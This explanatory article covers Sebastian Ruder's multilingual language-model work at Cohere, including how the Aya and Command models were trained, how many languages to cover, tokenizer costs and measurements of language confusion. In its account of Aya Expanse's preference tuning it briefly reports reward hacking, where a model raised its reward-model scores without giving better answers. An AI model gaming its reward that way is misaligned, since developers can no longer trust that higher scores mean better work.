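# Sebastian Ruder's multilingual language model work at Cohere

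## Ruder's role at Cohere and how its models are made

Sebastian Ruder is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. During 2024 he led the multilingual team at Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models for businesses. Developers train most such models on English and Chinese text, as Axios noted in *New AI polyglot launched to help fill massive language gap in field* (2024), and people who write in other languages tend to get worse answers. Cohere's Command models and its research lab's Aya models are each meant to serve many languages. Ruder worked on three problems that anyone building a multilingual model faces: how many languages to include, how to get the model to answer in the user's language, and how to tell whether it works for people who do not write in English.

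Ruder studied computational linguistics in Heidelberg and Dublin, and took his PhD at Ireland's Insight Research Centre for Data Analytics while working for AYLIEN, a Dublin text-analytics start-up. He then joined Google DeepMind as a research scientist. On 12 February 2024 he announced his move to Cohere in a post on his newsletter, *Thoughts on the 2024 AI Job Market*. By 6 February 2025, when he gave the talk *Multilingual LLM Evaluation in Practical Settings* (2025), he was at Meta in Berlin, and his biography listed Cohere as a former job. He was therefore at Cohere for roughly a year at most, though neither that biography nor the one on his *About* page gives the month he changed jobs. In November 2025 the *About* page still listed him at Meta, working on the multilingual abilities of language models and on their evaluation.

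Ruder published little of his own writing while at Cohere. The 2024 *Sitemap* of his newsletter, *NLP News*, lists five posts, four of them from February to May: the job-market post, one on machine translation, one on the Command R+ model and one on how to evaluate language models. In the Command R+ post, of 15 April, he wrote that he had contributed to the launch of Command R and R+ and would discuss more details once the technical report was out. He never published that follow-up in the newsletter, where the newest entry as of 8 June 2026 was still the evaluation post of 13 May 2024. Nearly all the technical information about his work at Cohere therefore comes from papers he co-wrote.

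### A company and its lab

Cohere sells its Command models to businesses, which use them for tasks such as answering questions from their own documents. Its research lab, Cohere For AI, is now called Cohere Labs. BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs* describes the lab as a non-profit division of the company. Fadaee succeeded Sara Hooker as its head.

Aya, the lab's project, began as a year-long volunteer effort in which 2,997 people in 119 countries wrote and corrected prompts and answers. The effort produced 204,114 examples in 65 languages, according to *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024). The first model, Aya 101, came out on 13 February 2024, the day after Ruder's announcement. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues built it on mT5, an older model from outside Cohere (*Aya Model*, 2024).

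With the next model, Aya 23, the lab switched to the company's own technology. Since then, the Aya and Command lines have differed far more in purpose than in how they are made. The larger version of Aya 23 is Command R with further training, and another Command model, R+, generated many of the answers used to train both versions. Cohere's terms of use prohibit customers from training models on such output, but the lab got an exception, as Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues (2024) disclose in *Aya 23*. The later Aya Expanse report lists 45 authors, 33 of whom give only the company as their affiliation, and Hooker and Fadaee also co-wrote the company's *Command A* report. Customers can call Aya models through the same chat interface as Command, according to Cohere's documentation.

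### From raw text to an assistant

A request in Turkish, one of the 23 languages of the Command series, can illustrate the stages of building a model. A user types *Komşuma kısa bir teşekkür notu yaz*, which means "Write a short thank-you note to my neighbour".

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the pieces that a model handles as single units. Aryabumi and colleagues used byte-pair encoding, a common method that starts from the smallest units and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, in this case until the vocabulary reaches 256,000 tokens. The mix of languages in the sample strongly affects how words are split. The Turkish word *komşuma*, "to my neighbour", consists of *komşu* (neighbour), *-m* (my) and *-a* (to). If the sample contains plenty of Turkish, *komşu* may well get its own token. If it contains almost none, the word is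 split into fragments of a letter or two, and the user waits longer and pays more for the same request. The team therefore balanced the sample across languages. They also normalised the characters so that the same word would not have two spellings, since a computer can store *ş* either as one character or as an *s* plus a cedilla.

A large vocabulary uses many of a model's parameters because each token needs its own row of numbers. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23, each of the 256,000 tokens has a row of 4,096 numbers, for a total of 1.05 billion parameters, or about 13 per cent of the model. In the 35-billion-parameter version, the share is 6 per cent.

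The next step is pre-training, the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a collection of typically trillions. Suppose it has reached *Komşuma kısa bir teşekkür* and gives the right continuation, *notu*, a probability of 1 per cent. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability; at 50 per cent, the penalty would be 0.7. For a later model, *Command A* (2025), Cohere combined web text and code with synthetic data, examples from human annotators and material from data vendors, and chose the proportions by experimenting on smaller models. Languages missing at this stage are hard to add afterwards, which is why Aya 23 covers exactly the languages in Command R's pre-training.

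A model that has only been pre-trained is a poor assistant. Given the Turkish request, it might well produce another request like it, since text often continues that way. Post-training, which covers everything after pre-training, makes the model useful.

The first step of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), on prompts paired with good answers. The model still predicts the next token, but in the Command A recipe only the answer's tokens count towards the penalty, so it learns to write answers rather than prompts. Good pairs in languages such as Turkish are scarce, so the lab had to find other sources of examples. Aya 23's pool held 55.7 million examples made by putting existing datasets into templates, 1.1 million translations, and 1.63 million answers that Command R+ generated directly in the target language. Native speakers wrote about 55,000 examples, roughly one in a thousand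 by count, though the training run drew only about 10.5 million samples and may not have drawn them evenly.

Aya 23 stopped at SFT. Its successor, Aya Expanse, went on to preference tuning, as did Command A. Imagine two Turkish thank-you notes, both grammatical, one of which sounds like a neighbour and the other like translated English. Preference tuning makes the model favour the first. Because people cannot compare millions of answers by hand, developers train a reward model, a second model that scores answers in their place. Cohere's for Command A is of the Bradley–Terry type, in which the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

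P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A two-point lead means an 88 per cent chance of winning. Preference tuning depends on the reward model being able to tell good Turkish from bad. If it cannot, the tuning will teach the language model the wrong preferences.

To train Aya Expanse, Dang, Singh and colleagues (2024) gathered answers to each prompt from a pool of models, scored them with a reward model and used the best one for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then paired the best answer with the worst for direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Next, they ran three rounds in which the model generated new answers, the reward model ranked them, and the team trained the model on the new pairs. Further rounds brought little improvement and sometimes led to reward hacking, in which a model earns higher scores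 without giving better answers.

The team also measured how much each step increased the share of comparisons that the 8-billion-parameter model won against Google's Gemma 2 9B across 23 languages. Aya 23 had won 39.1 per cent, and better SFT data raised this to 48.2. Merging, which averages the parameters of several separately trained versions, added 5.1 points, and preference tuning added another 7.1, bringing the total to 60.4. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the comparisons. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini as judge, the final result was 9.3 points higher, a bigger difference than any single step had made. The figures are therefore much more useful for comparing the steps under one judge than for measuring how good the model is.

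In the last stage, release, Cohere published the weights of Aya 23, Aya Expanse and Command A, so the Turkish user can download a model and run it without Cohere's servers. The 8-billion-parameter versions are small enough for consumer hardware. However, Cohere's model card *Aya Expanse 32B* lists a non-commercial licence, and Command A has the same kind, so a firm could not simply build a paid note-writing service on either. Aya 101's licence allows commercial use.

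### Why he joined, and what he warned of

Ruder put openness first among his reasons for choosing Cohere. The company built proprietary models for enterprises, he wrote, but it supported open work through its lab, which had published more than 30 papers in 2023 and was running Aya. He also wanted to agree with his employer's aims. Making models accessible across languages was a personal goal, and it helped Cohere's business because customers could then reach users around the world. He also liked that the firm had working processes but little red tape, that he could work remotely with a new baby at home, and that he already knew some colleagues from DeepMind. His account is good evidence of his motives but weak evidence about the company, since he had just joined and included a link to its vacancies.

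In a later outside audit of 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) names the Aya family as the best example of transparent reporting on multilingual tests and places Command R+ among the models with sparse evidence. By that measure, the openness that attracted Ruder was more characteristic of the lab than of the company.

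In the post, Ruder is gloomier about the field as a whole. He noted that the papers on GPT-3 and PaLM still described the models' architecture and data, but those on GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini revealed nothing about either. Industry researchers had come to publish very little about language models, and he thought some advances might surface only as patents. Research was also moving into very large projects, with more than 200 authors for GPT-4 and more than 900 for Gemini. Such projects drew people away from other directions, including alternatives to the Transformer, the architecture these models use. They also made it harder to publish individual contributions, which tended to get lost in one collective report.

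He wrote little about safety. He said that researchers had to consider the safe and responsible use of the technology because research now reached products quickly, and that businesses adopting it needed to assess biases and risks and define suitable guardrails. One of his tests for an employer was whether it prioritised safety and ethics and put safeguards in place. He said Cohere aimed to develop its models responsibly and "to serve humanity", but he did not describe its safeguards.

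### Whose work it was

The warning about collective reports applies to Ruder's record. He is an author of three of the five main Aya and Command publications from these years.

| Publication | Date | Authors | Ruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Dataset, Singh and colleagues | February 2024 | 33 | author |
| Aya 101, Üstün and colleagues | February 2024 | 17 | not named as author |
| Aya 23, Aryabumi and colleagues | May 2024 | 21 | author |
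| Aya Expanse, Dang and colleagues | December 2024 | 45 | thanked, not an author |
| *Command A* | 2025 | more than 200 | author |

None of this establishes what Ruder did. The Command A author list is alphabetical and gives no roles. Aya 23 marks three people as first authors, and he is not one of them. Cohere's own copy of Aya 23, dated 22 May 2024, lists 16 names, while the version that Aryabumi and colleagues posted publicly lists 21, with Cohere's co-founder Aidan Gomez among the additions. Volunteers had been working on the Aya Dataset for most of a year before Ruder announced his move.

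Ruder's absence from an author list is just as hard to interpret. Dang and colleagues thank him among those who supported "various aspects" of Aya Expanse, which they built on the Command series. His team's purpose was to improve Command's multilingual abilities. As head of that team, he presumably had more influence on Command than being one name in 200 suggests, but the published record neither confirms this nor shows where he had it.

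What he chose to present in person is a somewhat better guide. For the February 2025 talk, he picked two studies with co-authors from his Cohere period. One is about language confusion, where a model answers in a language the user did not want. The other is about how quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, affects quality in different languages.

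## How many languages one model should cover

In February 2024 Cohere's research lab released Aya 101, a model for 101 languages. Three months later it released Aya 23, which covers 23. Aryabumi and colleagues, including Ruder, justified the smaller number by citing the curse of multilinguality, in which a model of fixed size gets worse at each language as it covers more of them. The term comes from *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), for which Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues at Facebook AI trained similar models on between 7 and 100 languages. They tested the models on XNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved scores, especially in languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, scores fell in every language. Overall accuracy fell from 71.8 per cent with 7 languages to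 67.7 per cent with 100.

The argument for fewer languages has three premises. A model's capacity is finite and depends mainly on its number of parameters. All of its languages share that capacity. Past some point, each added language hurts performance in the others more than it helps. If these premises are true, a developer who wants good answers in every supported language should support fewer languages.

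### Testing the premises

A model's capacity is finite, but a hundred languages may not come close to filling it. In *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text inside a model. Good multilingual embeddings place *dog* close to the German *Hund* and keep both further away from *cat*. One way to do this is to attach a short language tag to the numbers for each concept. The number of distinct tags grows exponentially with their length, so the length needed grows only logarithmically with the number of languages. Thirty extra numbers are enough for 7,000 languages, while the smaller Aya 23 model uses 4,096 numbers per token. However, the proof assumes that all languages share the same concepts, and it covers only how meanings lie relative to one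 another. A model must also learn each language's words and grammar, which surely takes more room than a tag.

Vocabulary size is a tighter constraint. When Conneau's team made their model wider, the 30-language version caught up with the 7-language one, but the 100-language version still lagged. They blamed the vocabulary, which they had fixed at 150,000 tokens shared by all languages. In another test, they enlarged it from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens while holding total parameters constant, and average accuracy rose by 2.8 per cent. Cohere later also chose a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

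The second premise, that languages share capacity, is true but incomplete, because text in one language can also improve a model in another. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 small models for 252 languages. They found that adding a billion tokens from ten similar languages helped a language with a million tokens as much as 22 per cent more of its own text would, but hurt a language with a billion tokens as much as losing 63 per cent of its text. But these models had at most 45 million parameters, and the smaller Aya 23 is almost 180 times that size.

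Researchers disagree about which languages help which. Chang and colleagues found that similar grammar mattered most and shared vocabulary added little. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured transfer between 38 languages in models with 2 billion parameters and found that sharing a script had the largest effect. Shared spelling may have counted for less in Chang's results because the team kept a separate, fixed tokenizer for each target language. In *ATLAS*, English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether Slavic languages gain more from Russian than from English. The two did about equally well until they took up more than half of the training text, after which Russian was slightly better, but a mix of both worked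 best.

The third premise is about the size of the cost, and here the evidence has changed most since 2019. Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and fitted this formula for the loss, the average penalty a model receives for its predictions:

loss = L∞ + A · K^0.11 / N^α + B · K^−0.04 / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens per language; the remaining letters are constants. The exponent 0.11 means that more languages require a somewhat larger model, and −0.04 means that each language needs slightly less text because the others help. To cover four times as many languages without performing worse in any of them, a model needs to be 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as much text in total, or 32 per cent less per language.

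The curse is mild, but training compute still rises by a factor of 3.8, since it is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of text. Training four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times as much compute as training one of them. A single shared model therefore saves very little training compute, and the main gain is having one model to run instead of four.

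Foroutan and colleagues found no significant curse in models with 3 billion parameters. They trained each on 100 billion tokens, always 40 per cent English, and divided the rest among 25 to 400 languages. When each language's share matched its share of the web data, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages, and the loss on the other languages held steady too. When the team boosted rare languages, the loss rose slightly on English, from 2.675 to 2.707, and by up to 0.1 on other languages. The boost was so strong that a language with a thousandth of another's text received about an eighth as much training. The team blames the noisy text available in rare languages. But the losses may have held steady without the boost because the rarest languages took up too few tokens to affect the others much, and the model probably learned little of those rare languages.

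Experiments by Bafna and colleagues on small models support the same conclusion. Quality declined in four of their eight set-ups, and the other four were generally those in which the tested languages kept plenty of text. The case for fewer languages therefore depends mostly on a developer's resources. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train more on some languages only by training less on others, while one with a larger model and more good text can avoid most of the loss.

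### From 101 languages to 23

The lab built Aya 101 on mT5 because few other pre-trained models had been trained on so many languages. Üstün and colleagues classed 51 of the 101 languages as lower-resourced, including Hausa, Igbo and Gujarati. They fine-tuned the model on 203 million examples, of which 21.5 per cent were in English, compared with 39 per cent in xP3, an earlier fine-tuning collection. Most of the examples came from xP3x, an enlarged version of xP3. About 27 million came from the Aya Collection, which has 513 million examples and combines the human-written Aya Dataset with templated and translated material. The Aya Dataset supplied only about one training example in a thousand, but 56 per cent of it was in lower-resourced languages, compared with 14 per cent of xP3x. In seven languages, human raters preferred Aya 101 to mT0x, a version of the older mT0 model extended to 101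 languages using xP3x, 75 per cent of the time.

Aryabumi and colleagues called Aya 23 "an experiment in depth vs breadth". They fine-tuned it on the same kinds of examples as Aya 101, but in only 23 languages. Both sizes of the model did better than Aya 101 on almost every test.

| Test | Aya 101 (13B) | Aya 23 (8B) | Aya 23 (35B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative tasks, accuracy (%) | 62.1 | 67.6 | 70.8 |
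| Multilingual MMLU, accuracy (%) | 41.1 | 48.2 | 58.2 |
| School mathematics, accuracy (%) | 8.1 | 36.6 | 53.7 |
| Translation into English (spBLEU) | 35.9 | 39.5 | 43.0 |
| Translation from English (spBLEU) | 30.4 | 34.8 | 37.8 |
| Summarisation (ROUGE-L) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 30.9 |
| Harmful answers (%, lower is better) | 84.0 | 51.9 | 26.2 |

The report's headline relative gains are up to 14 per cent on discriminative tasks (where the model picks from given answers), 20 per cent on generative tasks and 41.6 per cent on multilingual MMLU (a translated multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects). These figures match the 35-billion-parameter version, which is almost three times the size of Aya 101. The smaller version gained 9 per cent on discriminative tasks and 17 per cent on multilingual MMLU, but nothing on summarisation.

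Professional annotators in five languages preferred the smaller Aya 23 in 50.8 per cent of comparisons and Aya 101 in 35.6 per cent, with ties making up the rest. In English the two were nearly level, at 43 and 44 per cent. The annotators preferred the larger Aya 23 to Aya 101 by 57.6 per cent to 30.8 per cent. They rated unfinished versions of Aya 23, so the final models may do better. GPT-4, acting as judge in ten languages, preferred the smaller Aya 23 in 82.4 per cent of comparisons.

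It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from dropping languages, because nearly everything else changed too. The new base model was more recent and had different pre-training data; mT5, the old base, had seen no computer code. The architecture also changed. *ChiKhaPo* (2025) lists Aya 101 as an encoder-decoder, which reads the input with one part and writes with another, and Aya 23 as a decoder, which uses the same part for both. Command R+ now wrote the answers in the synthetic examples directly in each language. Aryabumi and colleagues credit both the stronger base and the shorter list of languages, without separating their effects.

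Other results in their report suggest that the base model mattered a great deal. Google's Gemma 1.1 7B, trained mainly on English, scored 47.6 per cent on multilingual MMLU, and Mistral 7B scored 44.6. Neither developer explicitly claimed that its model supported many languages, yet both models beat Aya 101, and Gemma came within a point of the smaller Aya 23 model. Aya 101 solved only 10 per cent of the school mathematics problems even in English, so its weakness there was probably more in arithmetic than in languages.

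The formula from Longpre's team also suggests that the number of languages is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. To go from 23 to 101 languages without getting worse, a model would need to be about 1.4 times as large and train on 2.9 times as much text. An 8-billion-parameter model would have to grow to about 11.5 billion, and Aya 101 had 13 billion, so on size alone it should have kept up with the smaller Aya 23. This is a rough check, since the formula assumes equal amounts of text per language and predicts loss, not test scores.

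The Aya team showed that a modern model for 23 languages beats an older one for 101 in the languages that both cover. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) goes further, describing the move to fewer languages as the team realising that the extra ones were hurting performance. A proper test of that claim would train two models with the same architecture, size and computing budget, and change only the list of languages. Foroutan's experiments are much closer to that.

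The same caution applies to safety. On 120 adversarial prompts in each of six languages, GPT-4 rated 84 per cent of Aya 101's answers as harmful, compared with 26.2 per cent for the larger Aya 23. In Italian, the larger Aya 23's rate was still 40 per cent. None of the three models had targeted safety training, so Aryabumi and colleagues treat the scores as a measure of how much safety work remained. In a separate test using prompts about identity groups, Aya 23 was less toxic than Aya 101 in every language tested except English. Its English descriptions of Black and white people, particularly women, were more likely to be toxic than Aya 101's.

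The report acknowledges that the shorter list of 23 languages reaches about half of the world's population but is a tiny fraction of the roughly 7,000 in use, and that languages of Asia and Africa are underrepresented. The new model does not cover Hausa, Igbo or Gujarati, for example.

### Command R+ and the price of a token

The figure of 23 came from Cohere's commercial models. In his post *Command R+* (2024), Ruder wrote that the company had pre-trained the model on 23 languages but focused on ten that matter in international business: English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Brazilian Portuguese, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Simplified Chinese. Neither his post nor the Aya 23 report includes an experiment showing that 23 languages work better than 15 or 40.

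Ruder also pointed out that languages cost more to process when a tokenizer cuts their text into more pieces, a difference that test scores do not capture. According to a chart in his post, OpenAI's tokenizer of the time produced 1.67 times as many tokens as Cohere's from the same Japanese text. If both companies charged the same price per token, a Japanese firm would pay OpenAI 67 per cent more to process that text. The extra tokens also take up more of the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Ruder cited earlier research that called this a "double unfairness", since speakers of such languages pay more and also get worse results.

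Ruder worked for the company whose tokenizer came out ahead, and the chart used that tokenizer as its unit of measurement. But anyone with both tokenizers can count the tokens, so the figure is easier to check than most vendors' claims. The example is weaker in assuming equal prices per token. What matters to a customer is the price of the whole text, and cheaper tokens can make up for a less efficient tokenizer.

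The figure is also old. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) gives vocabularies of 200,019 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 255,029 for Aya Expanse, 151,665 for Qwen2.5 and 128,256 for Llama 3.1. A larger vocabulary has more room for whole Japanese words, but its size does not show how it is divided among languages, so these numbers cannot replace the 1.67. Cohere has also kept working on tokenization, and Noqta's *Cohere Launches Command A+* (2026) reports a 20 per cent improvement in how the company's newest model tokenizes Arabic.

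### Teaching a language in the prompt

Even Aya 101 left out nearly 99 per cent of the world's languages. In *True Zero-shot MT*, another post from early 2024, Ruder discussed a way to reach some of them without any pre-training data. He noted that researchers can find web text in about 1,500 languages, but little or none in some 5,500 others. Many of those have the materials a human learner would use, such as a word list, some translated sentences and perhaps a grammar book. A model that can read a long enough prompt can use all of these at once. Because its parameters don't change, the new language takes up none of the capacity that pre-trained languages share.

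His main example was Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), a test built around Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers that is essentially absent from pre-training data. To set a human baseline, Garrett Tanzer, the test's first author, read the grammar for more than ten hours and then translated over several weeks. All the models in the original study did worse than Tanzer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in far more text, then improved substantially on translation into Kalamang. Google reported nearly human-level results, where the human was a diligent learner with a book rather than a native speaker.

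Ruder called this an impressive feat but wanted to see it compared with more efficient methods, such as light fine-tuning or retrieving only the relevant passages. He also noted that many underrepresented languages are mainly spoken and have no standard spelling, so a text model is of limited use to their speakers. For those languages, he was more hopeful about models that also handle speech and images. Translation is also a narrower task than the ones people give an assistant. A grammar book may help a model translate a sentence about a sick child, but it contains no medical advice written by and for Kalamang speakers.

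### Coverage since 2024

After Ruder's time at Cohere, both the lab and the company moved back towards more languages.

| Model | Released | Languages | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | February 2024 | 101 | 13B |
| Command R+ | April 2024 | 23 | 104B |
| Aya 23 | May 2024 | 23 | 8B and 35B |
| Aya Expanse | late 2024 | 23 | 8B and 32B |
| Tiny Aya | 2026 | more than 70 | 3.35B |
| Command A+ | May 2026 | 48 | 218B, of which 25B active |

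Aya Expanse kept the 23 languages and improved the post-training. An outside study, *Hearing to Translate* (2025), used the 32-billion-parameter Aya Expanse as its medium-sized translation model instead of Google's Gemma 3 27B, partly because Aya did better in more language pairs.

Command A+ roughly doubled Cohere's coverage, to 48 languages. This mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can store more without a matching rise in running costs. Its licence allows commercial use (Cohere, 2026). The languages include all the official languages of the European Union, which Cohere (2026) presents in its launch post as a benefit for organisations working under the EU's AI Act. Market considerations helped determine the list, as they did for the ten focus languages of Command R+.

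Tiny Aya is the hardest test of the curse of multilinguality in the series. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) describes it as a family of 3.35-billion-parameter models for more than 70 languages across Europe, Africa, West Asia, South Asia and the Asia-Pacific region. It covers three times as many languages as the smaller Aya 23 model with less than half the parameters. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), Tiny Aya was strongly skewed towards the languages with the most resources and underperformed on low- and medium-resource ones. Limited capacity could explain this pattern, but so could a shortage of good text in the weaker languages, which a larger model would not fix.

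## Getting a model to answer in the user's language

A model that covers a language may still not answer in it. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) named this problem language confusion and found that Meta's Llama 3 70B answered none of a hundred Korean prompts entirely in Korean. Ruder and his four co-authors all worked at Cohere. The paper credits him equally with Kelly Marchisio and Wei-Yin Ko and gives his address for correspondence, so his part in it is clearer than in the Command or Aya reports.

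A model can use the wrong language for a whole answer, a line or a single word. When asked in Japanese for an article on rowing, Llama 3 answered entirely in English. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B began an explanation in Chinese of the uses of oil, then switched to German. Command R put the English word *would* in the middle of a sentence in a Korean text on digital citizenship.

Bilingual people also mix languages, which linguists call code-switching, and a test must not penalize a model for mixing them as its users do. The Japanese sentence *AI に関する記事を書きます* ("I will write an article about AI") contains two Latin letters, but no Japanese reader would find them odd. *AI* is acceptable here, unlike *would* in the Korean text, because a fluent speaker would write it, a judgement that a program can only approximate.

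### The benchmark

The team's Language Confusion Benchmark has 2,600 monolingual prompts, which the model should answer in the language of the prompt, and 4,500 cross-lingual prompts, which ask in English for an answer in another language. The prompts cover 15 languages, including French, Turkish, Hindi and Vietnamese. Most come from public collections, and Cohere's annotators wrote the rest.

A program called fastText identifies the language of each line longer than four words. Finding single stray words is harder. For Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese, the team searched for words from an English dictionary, leaving out capitalised entries so that names and acronyms like *AI* would pass. For languages in the Latin alphabet, they searched only for characters from other scripts. Three scores follow:

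LPR (line-level pass rate) = answers with no wrong-language line / all answers

WPR (word-level pass rate) = answers with no wrong-language line and no stray word / answers with no wrong-language line

LCPR (language confusion pass rate) = 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR)

The last is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one in flawless Arabic. Its LPR is 1 per cent, but its WPR is 100 per cent because WPR counts only the Arabic answer. The harmonic mean is 2 × 1 × 100 / 101, or about 2 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would be about 50 per cent.

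These were the line-level pass rates in 2024, in per cent:

| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual | Cross-lingual, complex prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 81.4 | 67.7 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 | 50.5 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 68.1 | 39.0 |
| Command R, August 2024 update | 98.9 | 93.1 | 81.7 |
| Command R+ | 99.2 | 91.2 | 78.9 |
| Command R+, August 2024 update | 99.3 | 95.4 | 89.6 |
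| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 | 82.1 |

Meta had nearly eliminated the monolingual problem by the version after Llama 3, so Llama 3's scores are out of date. Cross-lingual requests remained harder for every model, especially when the prompt was complex. The complex prompts were also much longer, with a median of 159 words, but Marchisio and colleagues found no clear effect of length. Command R passed 43 per cent of the shortest third of prompts, 28 per cent of the middle third and 38 per cent of the longest. But GPT-4's pass rate fell from 89 per cent on the shortest third to 72 per cent on the longest, so length may matter for some models.

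Command R also did worse when the language was named as part of the task. It passed 69 per cent of the time on prompts like "Write an essay in Korean", compared with 85 to 87 per cent when a separate instruction like "Reply in French" came at the start or end of the prompt.

### Where the wrong language comes from

Most of Llama 3's language confusion arose in post-training, which lowered its monolingual pass rate from 94.8 to 46.0 per cent, while Command R's rose from 86.3 to 98.6 per cent. To find out why, the team tuned the pre-trained Command R in several ways, and also tried putting worked examples in the prompt without tuning.

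| Pre-trained Command R with | Monolingual LPR | Cross-lingual LPR | Monolingual WPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing added | 86.2 | 1.1 | 98.7 |
| one example in the prompt | 94.1 | 90.7 | 100.0 |
| five examples in the prompt | 99.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| English SFT | 77.8 | 78.3 | 96.2 |
| English SFT and preference tuning | 74.3 | 85.7 | 90.9 |
| multilingual SFT | 98.3 | 78.2 | 95.5 |
| multilingual SFT and preference tuning | 98.9 | 89.4 | 93.4 |

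Tuning on English alone made the model more likely to answer monolingual requests in the wrong language. Tuning on a multilingual mixture that was still 90 per cent English almost eliminated this problem at the line level, so the fix needs little data in other languages. Multilingual SFT did not help with cross-lingual requests, probably because those prompts are in English and the model mainly has to learn to follow an English instruction.

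Preference tuning improved cross-lingual answers but also increased the number of stray words. One hypothesis in the paper is that tuning can lower the probability of words that are common in its training data, such as everyday English ones, making rarer words relatively more likely. This is hard to reconcile with the result, because the stray words the measure counts as errors are English.

Examples in the prompt worked very well on the pre-trained model, even though they were in languages other than the one it had to write. On the finished Command R, a single example raised the cross-lingual pass rate from 68.1 to 82.9 per cent but cut the monolingual rate from 98.6 to 68.3 per cent. When the example was in another language, the model answered English questions properly in English only 5.5 per cent of the time. Developers can therefore add an example to cross-lingual requests but should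 not add one to every request.

### The moment of the switch

A model gives every possible next token a score *z* and turns the scores into probabilities. The temperature *T* controls how strongly the probabilities favour the top candidates:

P(token i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

In nucleus sampling, the program keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, then draws one of them at random. In the paper's toy example, the text so far is *the quick brown*, and the candidates are *fox*, *dog*, *cube*, the Chinese word for fox and *after*. With a threshold of 0.75 and a temperature of 1, the Chinese word has a 16 per cent chance. At a temperature of 0.5, the combined probability of the first three words exceeds the threshold, so the Chinese word drops out.

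The team looked for such moments in Command R's answers to 15 Chinese prompts and found nine places where English appeared, which they called confusion points. On average, the model was choosing among 3.6 tokens at these points, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. Nine cases is a small sample, but a larger test of temperature gave consistent results. Command R's monolingual WPR fell from 97.2 per cent at a temperature of 0 to 86.5 at a temperature of 1 (the paper's text gives 83.5), with Japanese and Chinese affected most. Its LPR fell only from 98.8 to 96.8. A low temperature thus prevents stray words but does little to stop a model from writing whole lines in the wrong language.

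The evidence on beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once, is less reliable. A beam size of one and a temperature of 0 should both always pick the most probable token, but their cross-lingual pass rates were 74.1 and 68.1 per cent. That gap is much larger than the variation between repeated runs, so it casts doubt on the paper's finding that beam search beats nucleus sampling on cross-lingual requests.

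Later work also found that a low temperature cannot always keep a model in the right language. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) found that in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the most probable token was in the wrong language at 57 per cent of confusion points, so always taking the top token would not have helped there. A token in the right language was among the top three 99 per cent of the time. The proposed remedy is to block tokens from unwanted language families as the model writes.

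Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, examined Llama 3 8B with a tool that translates the model's state after each layer into the tokens it would predict at that stage. English tokens dominated through the early and middle layers, even when the final answer was in Arabic or Turkish. The target language overtook English in the last few layers in correct answers, but not at confusion points.

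They then replaced only the token at the confusion point with the one a multilingually tuned Llama 3 chose, which raised the LPR from 36.5 to 68.9 per cent. After that one change, the model often stayed in the right language.

Nie and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible, small computing units inside each layer, by measuring how much each one raised the probability of the wrong token. The influential ones clustered in the last layers. Switching off the 100 neurons that appeared most often among the influential ones had no effect, but switching off the 100 whose influence fell most after multilingual tuning raised the share of lines in the right language from 35.7 to 77.8 per cent. This lowered scores on two language-understanding tests by 1.5 points or less.

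The paper describes the result as on par with multilingual tuning for most languages, but the edited model reached only 50 per cent in Japanese and 40 per cent in Korean, compared with about 98 per cent for the tuned model. The best selection method also requires a multilingually tuned copy of the model, and anyone who has that copy could use it instead. The experiment is therefore more useful for explaining the problem than for fixing it.

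Others have tried to correct the model's internal state. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) computes a direction in that state for each of 18 languages and shifts the state along the direction as the model writes. *TLPO* (2026) instead trains the model at the token level, on the grounds that penalising a whole answer for a few words in the wrong language may also suppress the good content around them.

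### How far to trust the scores

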